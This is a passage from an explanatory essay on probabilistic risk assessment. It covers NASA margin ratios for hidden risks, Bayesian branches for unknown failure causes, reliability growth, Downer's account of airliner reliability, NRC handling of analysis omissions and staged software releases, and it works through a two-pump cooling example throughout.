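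The multiplication is valid only if the assessor knows both numbers. In practice the assessor is unsure of them, and the same mistake could make both too low. For example, the designers of A and B might have worked from the same wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a third number, the probability that A always fails and B is certainly imperfect. If the assessor puts this at 1 in 10,000, the limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000.

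## Adding a margin and revising it with experience

An allowance for a mistaken analysis depends on how likely a mistake is, which an assessor usually has to guess. Another approach uses the record of earlier systems. If they failed several times more often than estimated, an engineer can raise the next system's estimated failure rate by a similar factor, then lower it as the system runs without trouble.

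### NASA's margin ratios

Engineers routinely keep reserves for a spacecraft's cost, schedule and weight. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the Apollo, shuttle, Hubble and James Webb programs each cost 3 to 4.6 times the original estimate, adjusted for inflation. NASA's policies required no similar reserve for the calculated probability of losing a crew. In its 2014 report, the agency's safety advisory panel asked for a "healthy margin" between that probability and the highest risk NASA would accept, because the early flights of its new Moon rocket could be much riskier than calculated.

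The margin is meant to cover what NASA calls unknown and underappreciated risks. An unknown risk is missing from the analysis, while an underappreciated one is included but assigned far too low a probability. Benjamin and colleagues attribute both shuttle accidents to underappreciated risks, because engineers knew beforehand that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the shuttle.

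The margin can be expressed as the ratio of hidden risk to calculated risk. At a ratio of 4, the total risk, hidden plus calculated, is five times the calculated risk.

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Program behind the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or other uses, and a risk that has leveled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New system with familiar technology, little time pressure, and safety ahead of cost | Delta, first 75 flights |
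| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety comes first | Shuttle, if it had flown with its later improvements from the start |
| About 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
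| Up to 9 | New technology and extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soyuz and the related Molniya, first 75 flights |

Suppose the plant in the pump example is a new design that its owner built in a hurry, so that a ratio of 4 applies. The original estimate of 0.00011 becomes

P(loss of cooling) ≈ 0.00011 × (1 + 4) = 0.00055

or about 1 in 1,800. If the owner can accept one loss of cooling in 1,000 demands, the calculated figure must be below 1 in 5,000 to leave room for the margin. The original 1 in 9,000 passes.

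It should not have passed, because adding the blocked intake and shared pump failures raised the estimate to 0.0016, almost three times the figure with the margin. Benjamin and colleagues intend the ratios only for a full analysis whose results agree with experience of similar systems, not for one that knowingly leaves out important risks. A margin therefore can't replace the earlier checks.

Applying a ratio of 4 to the corrected estimate gives 0.008, which is nearly as bad as having one pump and hard to believe of two ordinary pumps. A smaller ratio makes more sense because the reviewer has already found some of the mistakes that the margin was meant to cover. Adding both this margin and the full allowance for an unsound analysis, which raised the original estimate to 0.0006, would count many of the same mistakes twice.

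### How far the evidence supports the ratios

Atlas, Delta and Soyuz had no full PRA to compare with their launch records, so for those rows Benjamin and colleagues estimated each rocket's early failure rate from how many launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas took 19 launches, which gives 53%. They then separated the known risks from the rest by looking at how the failure rate fell over time. They acknowledge that other methods give significantly different early rates, some higher and some lower.

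Two of the rows are also weaker than they look. By the paper's figures, Delta's early risk was about equal to its known risk, which would make its ratio roughly 0, not 1. The second row with a ratio of 2 describes a hypothetical shuttle program. The conference version of the paper justified that ratio with a program whose managers put safety first. The longer version instead cites the improvements made after Columbia but keeps the same ratio.

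The shuttle's ratio of 4 depends on the retrospective risk model. Just before the Challenger accident, the model's total risk was about five times the known risk. For the first flight, the total was 1 in 12 and the known risk was 1 in 42, which gives a margin ratio of only 2.5. The reactor record seems to support a ratio of 4, but three core melts are compatible with a true rate from 1.1 to 10.5 times the 1975 prediction, or margin ratios from 0.1 to 9.5, which is almost the full range in the table.

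With so few programs, it is also impossible to tell which conditions matter. Soyuz, for example, had extreme time pressure, new technology and a strict hierarchy all at once. The people who sorted the programs into these categories already knew how often the rockets had failed.

A broader count of 19 launch systems supports the general idea. About 28% of their first five launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of all their launches, a factor of 4. But Soyuz and Molniya made 43% of all the launches, so they dominate the 7% figure. If each of the 15 systems with at least five launches counts equally, the overall failure rate is 12% and the factor falls to 2.3. The evidence is good enough to justify doubling a new system's calculated risk, and perhaps raising it several-fold, but it can't show that a factor of 4 is better than a factor of 2.

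### A branch for unknown causes

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose adding a branch for unknown causes to the fault tree, under an OR gate. No one can calculate that branch's probability from the failure rates of parts, so the analyst works backward from the total, first judging how often systems of this type fail from any cause. Launch vehicles, for instance, have leveled off at about 1 failure in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli consider it unlikely that a new one would fail less often than 1 in 500.

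Let P_T be this total probability, P_K the probability of failure from the causes in the tree, and P_U the probability of failure from unknown causes. If known and unknown causes act independently, P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U, and therefore

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the tree gives a failure probability of 0.1 and similar systems suggest 0.3, so P_U, the probability of failure from unknown causes, is 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22. They also give both inputs a spread of possible values and run 10,000 simulated draws, which gives an average P_U of 0.23. The unknown causes are more than twice as likely to make the system fail as all the causes in the tree.

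Everett and Dezfuli let the tree's result, P_K, change the analyst's belief about the total, P_T, because otherwise a lower P_K would only produce a higher P_U and leave the total unchanged. They assume that the completeness of the analysis, P_K divided by P_T, is about 0.3. A tree result of 0.1 then implies a total of about 0.33, close to the 0.3 from similar systems. A result of 0.02 would have implied a total of about 0.07 and lowered the analyst's estimate.

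The assumed completeness of 0.3 is only an illustration, although it is close to the share of the first shuttle flight's risk that did not depend on hindsight. Completeness is another way to express the margin ratio, so a ratio of 4 means a completeness of 0.2. The method is still limited by the shortage of evidence, but it gives more weight to the record of similar systems.

Suppose similar plants have lost cooling on 11 of 20,000 demands, or 0.00055. With the original tree, the unknown branch would be 0.00044, or 80% of the total. The corrected tree gives 0.0016 for known causes alone, which is impossible if the total is 0.00055. A simple multiplier would not have revealed this conflict. To resolve it, the reviewer would have to find out whether those plants have better intakes, whether 10% is too high a share for common-cause failures, or whether the plants' records are incomplete.

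An analyst can also add a branch for unknown failures to each subsystem. A new valve design might then account for most of the risk even if its listed failure modes all look harmless. Years of successful operation lower the probabilities assigned to these branches but hardly change a conventional fault tree.

### How quickly new systems improve

Benjamin and colleagues found that early in the Soyuz, Atlas, Delta and shuttle programs, the total risk halved about every 40 flights. Their curve is

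P(n) = P₀ × e^(−0.018n)

where n is the number of flights so far. The starting value P₀ was 72% for Soyuz, 43% for Atlas, 36% for Delta and 13% for the shuttle. After 125 flights, about a tenth of the starting risk remains. They attribute the similar pace to a policy that all the programs shared: when a flight revealed a new cause of failure, engineers changed the design or the way they operated it.

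Learning this way can take many failures. Atlas's curve implies about 12 failures in its first 40 flights. The shuttle's curve implies three or four losses in its first 40 flights, but only one occurred. The shuttle's curve comes from the retrospective model rather than from counted failures, so it adds little independent support for the 40-flight figure.

Risks that engineers already knew about fell more slowly. They halved over about 770 flights for Soyuz and about 115 for the shuttle. The shuttle's risks may have fallen faster because every flight carried a crew.

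The engineer J. T. Duane had described a different curve in 1964, using data on aircraft and electrical power equipment. Duane divided the number of failures so far by the hours of operation so far, and found that this average fell as a power of the total hours T:

failures so far / hours so far = K × T^(−α)

K is a constant, and α measures how quickly engineers are removing the causes of failure. If α is 0.4, the average failure rate halves each time the total hours grow by a factor of 5.7, so each halving takes much longer than the last. The curve for rockets predicts that the risk at flight 40 will halve by flight 80, while Duane's curve predicts that this will take until about flight 226. Duane's is the safer choice for a long forecast, because engineers tend to remove the easiest faults to find first and the rockets' improvement slowed later.

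In Duane's data, hydromechanical devices began with failure rates up to 12 times their mature rates. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of 2 to better technology, the same factor as for the shuttle's known risks, and the remaining factor of 6 to hidden risks. That would give a margin ratio of 5.

### Learning from near misses

Engineers can learn faster from near misses, in which part of an accident happens without the harm, than from accidents. If each of two pumps fails on 1 demand in 100 and a tenth of those failures are shared, 1,000 demands will produce about 18 single-pump failures and one that stops both pumps. Each single-pump failure gives technicians a chance to find a problem, such as the wrong grease, before it disables the other pump too.

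In *Book Review*, Downer (2017) discusses Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of how airlines learn from near misses. Commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, roughly one per million miles. Downer attributes the improvement since then to a vast number of small changes to aircraft and to the organizations that run them.

A near miss is useful only if people treat it as a warning. Shuttle officials instead took the eroded O-rings as evidence of a safety factor. Benjamin and colleagues cite Starbuck and Milliken's argument that 24 successful flights had made NASA confident enough to keep "fine-tuning" the shuttle until it broke.

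The number of reported near misses is also a poor measure of risk, because it may rise when staff become more willing to report them. Some accidents give no partial warning, as when Ariane 5's two identical computers shut down within a tenth of a second of each other.

### Updating the pump estimate

To combine the estimate of 0.00055 with later experience, an analyst can use a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. It works like an imaginary record of past demands. If its first parameter is 1 and its mean is 0.00055, the record is equivalent to one failure in 1,818 demands. After n real demands with k failures, the new mean is

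(1 + k) / (1,818 + n)

After 1,000 demands without a failure, the estimated probability of failure per demand is 1 in 2,818, or about 0.00035. With one failure in those 1,000 demands, it would be 0.0007, which is higher than the initial estimate.

The first parameter represents how much the analyst trusts the starting estimate. If it were 10 and the mean stayed the same, the imaginary record would be ten failures in about 18,000 demands. A further 1,000 failure-free demands would then lower the estimate only to 0.00052. A reviewer should ask how the analyst chose both this parameter and the mean.

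Returning to the original estimate of 0.00011 would take about 7,300 demands without a failure. At one demand a month, a single plant would need about 600 years to accumulate that many, but 100 plants could do so in about six. Their records can be fully combined only if the plants and their operating conditions are alike.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much experience might carry over when a self-driving car moves to different conditions. In its example, an assessor begins with 80% confidence in the car, which rises to 84.4% after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to 89.9%, and more of them would add little.

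An analyst can also update the reliability estimate for one safeguard at a time. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) does this for an aircraft system that should switch off its machine-learning perception when necessary. The method counts how often the switch-off works, updates the estimated probability that it will work, and recalculates the risk to the whole system. Safeguards usually fail more often than the systems they protect, so useful evidence about them accumulates sooner.

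### Why airliners became so reliable

Critical systems in airliners have a target mean time to failure of a billion hours, which is too long to test in advance. Airliners have the longest record of any complex machine with such demanding targets. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks how regulators could have predicted airliners' reliability so well. Officially, regulators rely on tests of parts and calculations that combine the results, but a test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters.

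The FAA tests engines by running them at full power while a cannon fires dead birds into them. The birds must be freshly killed, because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many to fire and at what speed. Downer argues that such tests can't justify claims of one failure in a billion hours, yet the service records of most modern airliners are consistent with those claims.

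In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains why the last gains in reliability are so hard to achieve. An engineer who wants one failure in 10,000 hours has to anticipate conditions that arise about that often. For one in 100,000 hours, the engineer must also anticipate conditions ten times rarer, and so on, until the design depends on something no one thought to test.

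Downer argues that regulators actually rely on the record of earlier aircraft, because a new airliner differs so little from its predecessors that it will probably be about as reliable. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also investigate failures in great detail. After two de Havilland Comets were lost in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed. Such lessons stay useful only while the design stays much the same.

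Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2024) concludes that success with airliners is a reason to doubt claims of extreme reliability in other industries, because few of them can copy these practices.

#### How well the argument holds up

Downer's main test case is Concorde, which had a new wing and new alloys and flew more than twice as fast as today's airliners. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, but one crash is too few to support such a precise comparison. The 90% confidence interval for its crash rate runs from about 1 in 970,000 flights to 1 in 10,500. Even an airliner that crashes on average once in a million flights would have a 5% chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights.

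The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case for the argument because it was a modified version of a long-established aircraft. Downer treats its two crashes, and a door panel that blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, as signs that Boeing had stopped prioritizing reliability. He also acknowledges that regulators can never define exactly what counts as a light modification. His answer is reasonable, but it means that a long record protects passengers only if someone correctly judges which changes are small, and that judgment can be as hard to test as a calculation.

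Nuclear power has no comparable record. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011, and they differed in type, generation and adaptation to their sites. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only about a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the required reliability. He concludes that nuclear regulators really do depend on the tests and models that aviation regulators only appear to depend on.

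Downer's argument seems right about very small probabilities, but it is too pessimistic about what calculation and shared experience can achieve. The 1975 reactor study's estimate was too low by a factor of perhaps four, which is still close enough to be useful. Shared equipment failures at American reactors became much rarer, although the plants differ. Their operators can evidently learn from each other about pumps and valves, even if one plant's overall record is a poor guide to another's.

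If Downer is right, a technology without a long record may turn out to be reliable, but no one can know that in advance. Its builders can learn how reliable it is sooner by making many copies of one design and changing little at a time. Until they know, they should assume that a serious failure is possible and limit the damage it could do.

### Using the numbers in decisions

The best argument for PRA is that it can be useful even when its total is inaccurate. An owner choosing between two designs needs to know which is safer, and many errors affect both estimates equally. The teams at the ammonia plant, for example, agreed on the most likely accident even though they disagreed widely about its frequency. An analysis can also expose a weak point, such as a single valve that two backups depend on. Analysts must also write down their assumptions, which lets other people challenge them. Managers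 who reject a calculation still have to decide whether a system is safe enough, and they often use an unstated estimate to do so.

But a large omission can make the ranking wrong too. In the original pump analysis, the two pumps failing independently accounted for 91% of the risk, so a third pump looked like the best investment. With the blocked intake and shared failures included, a third pump would cut the risk by only about 5%, while protecting the intake would cut it by 31%.

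NASA had to decide whether to publish a risk estimate before Artemis II, its first crewed flight near the Moon since Apollo. According to KRDO, John Honeycutt, the chair of the mission management team, gave no specific estimate, although NASA had put the risk for the Orion capsule at 1 in 125 before an uncrewed flight in 2022. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* notes that the rocket and capsule had flown together only once before the April 2026 launch.

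In remarks quoted by Scientific American, Honeycutt told reporters that new rockets succeed only about half the time, but he thought Artemis II was in a much better position. His figure is lower than the 72% success rate for first-five launches in the launch record above. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* calls his reluctance understandable, because shuttle managers had badly underestimated the risk of the early flights.

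The shuttle's history is a better reason to publish an estimate with a margin than to withhold it. With a ratio of 4, for instance, 1 in 125 becomes 1 in 25. The 1 in 125 dates from before the earlier flight, so 1 in 25 is not an estimate for Artemis II. Publishing an estimate in this form would let outsiders question both the calculation and the ratio.

#### How the nuclear regulator treats omissions

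The NRC has encouraged PRA since 1995, partly to remove unnecessarily cautious rules. Its guidance distinguishes omissions that analysts know about from those they don't. Analysts might knowingly leave earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down, out of a plant's PRA. If these could affect a decision, the NRC expects the plant's owner to add them or show that they don't matter. One way to show this is a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome and checks that the effect on the total is negligible. If the owner does neither, NRC staff may reject the application. They also demand more justification as the calculated risk approaches the acceptable limit.

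No bounding analysis can cover an omission that nobody has noticed. To guard against such omissions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on safety margins in the design and on defense in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause an accident. Its guide to changes in a plant's license requires both alongside the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The NRC asks, among other things, whether a change would introduce a new common cause of failure, make human error more likely, or rely too much on procedures in place of equipment.

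Suppose the owner in the pump example wants one crew to service both pumps on the same day. A fault tree that treats the pumps as independent would show no increase in risk, but a reviewer checking defense in depth would notice that the crew could now make the same mistake on both.

Extra physical protection, such as a second barrier or a stronger pipe, can help even against a cause that no one has listed, as spare shutdown capacity did when control rods stuck at South Texas. A margin added to a calculation, such as multiplying a probability by five, makes a plant safer only if the result leads someone to change the design. However, adding physical protection gives no figure for the unknown risks, so nobody can show that the protection is sufficient.

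### Staged release and error budgets

Software companies can often gain experience with a new version at little risk by releasing it to a few users first. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, and a new version fails on 1 in 10,000. If 1% of requests go to the new version, about ten will fail on the first day, compared with 1,000 after a full release. Engineers can then restore the old version and look for the fault. If none of the 100,000 requests fails, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000 and send the new version more traffic.

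Many companies also set an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept in a given period. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. While some of the budget remains, programmers may keep releasing changes. Once they have used it up, they stop adding features and work on reliability, so the budget limits how much failure they cause while learning from real use.

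Salako and Muhammad describe a related method for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping". A company starts with a small deployment, and assessors use its failure-free record to cautiously estimate the chance that the next period will also pass without failures. The company expands the deployment only as that estimate improves.

Staging limits how many failures follow the first, but it does not make the first less likely. With the starting estimate of 0.00055 in the pump example, the chance of at least one loss of cooling in the next 1,000 demands is about 35%, whether those demands come in one stage or in twenty. One failed request hardly matters for a website, but if the first loss of cooling could melt a reactor core, a small first stage gives little protection. An error budget does not help there either, because a single accident would exceed any budget the public would accept.

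Engineers can sometimes make the first failure less harmful. The first shuttle flights carried ejection seats for this reason, and a new reactor can begin at low power. But running at low power may not reveal a fault that appears only at full power, just as releasing Healthcare.gov to 1% of users would not have shown how it would behave under full load. Faults that take years to appear are even harder to catch. The solid-state drives that failed after 32,768 hours, or about three years and nine months, would have passed any shorter trial.
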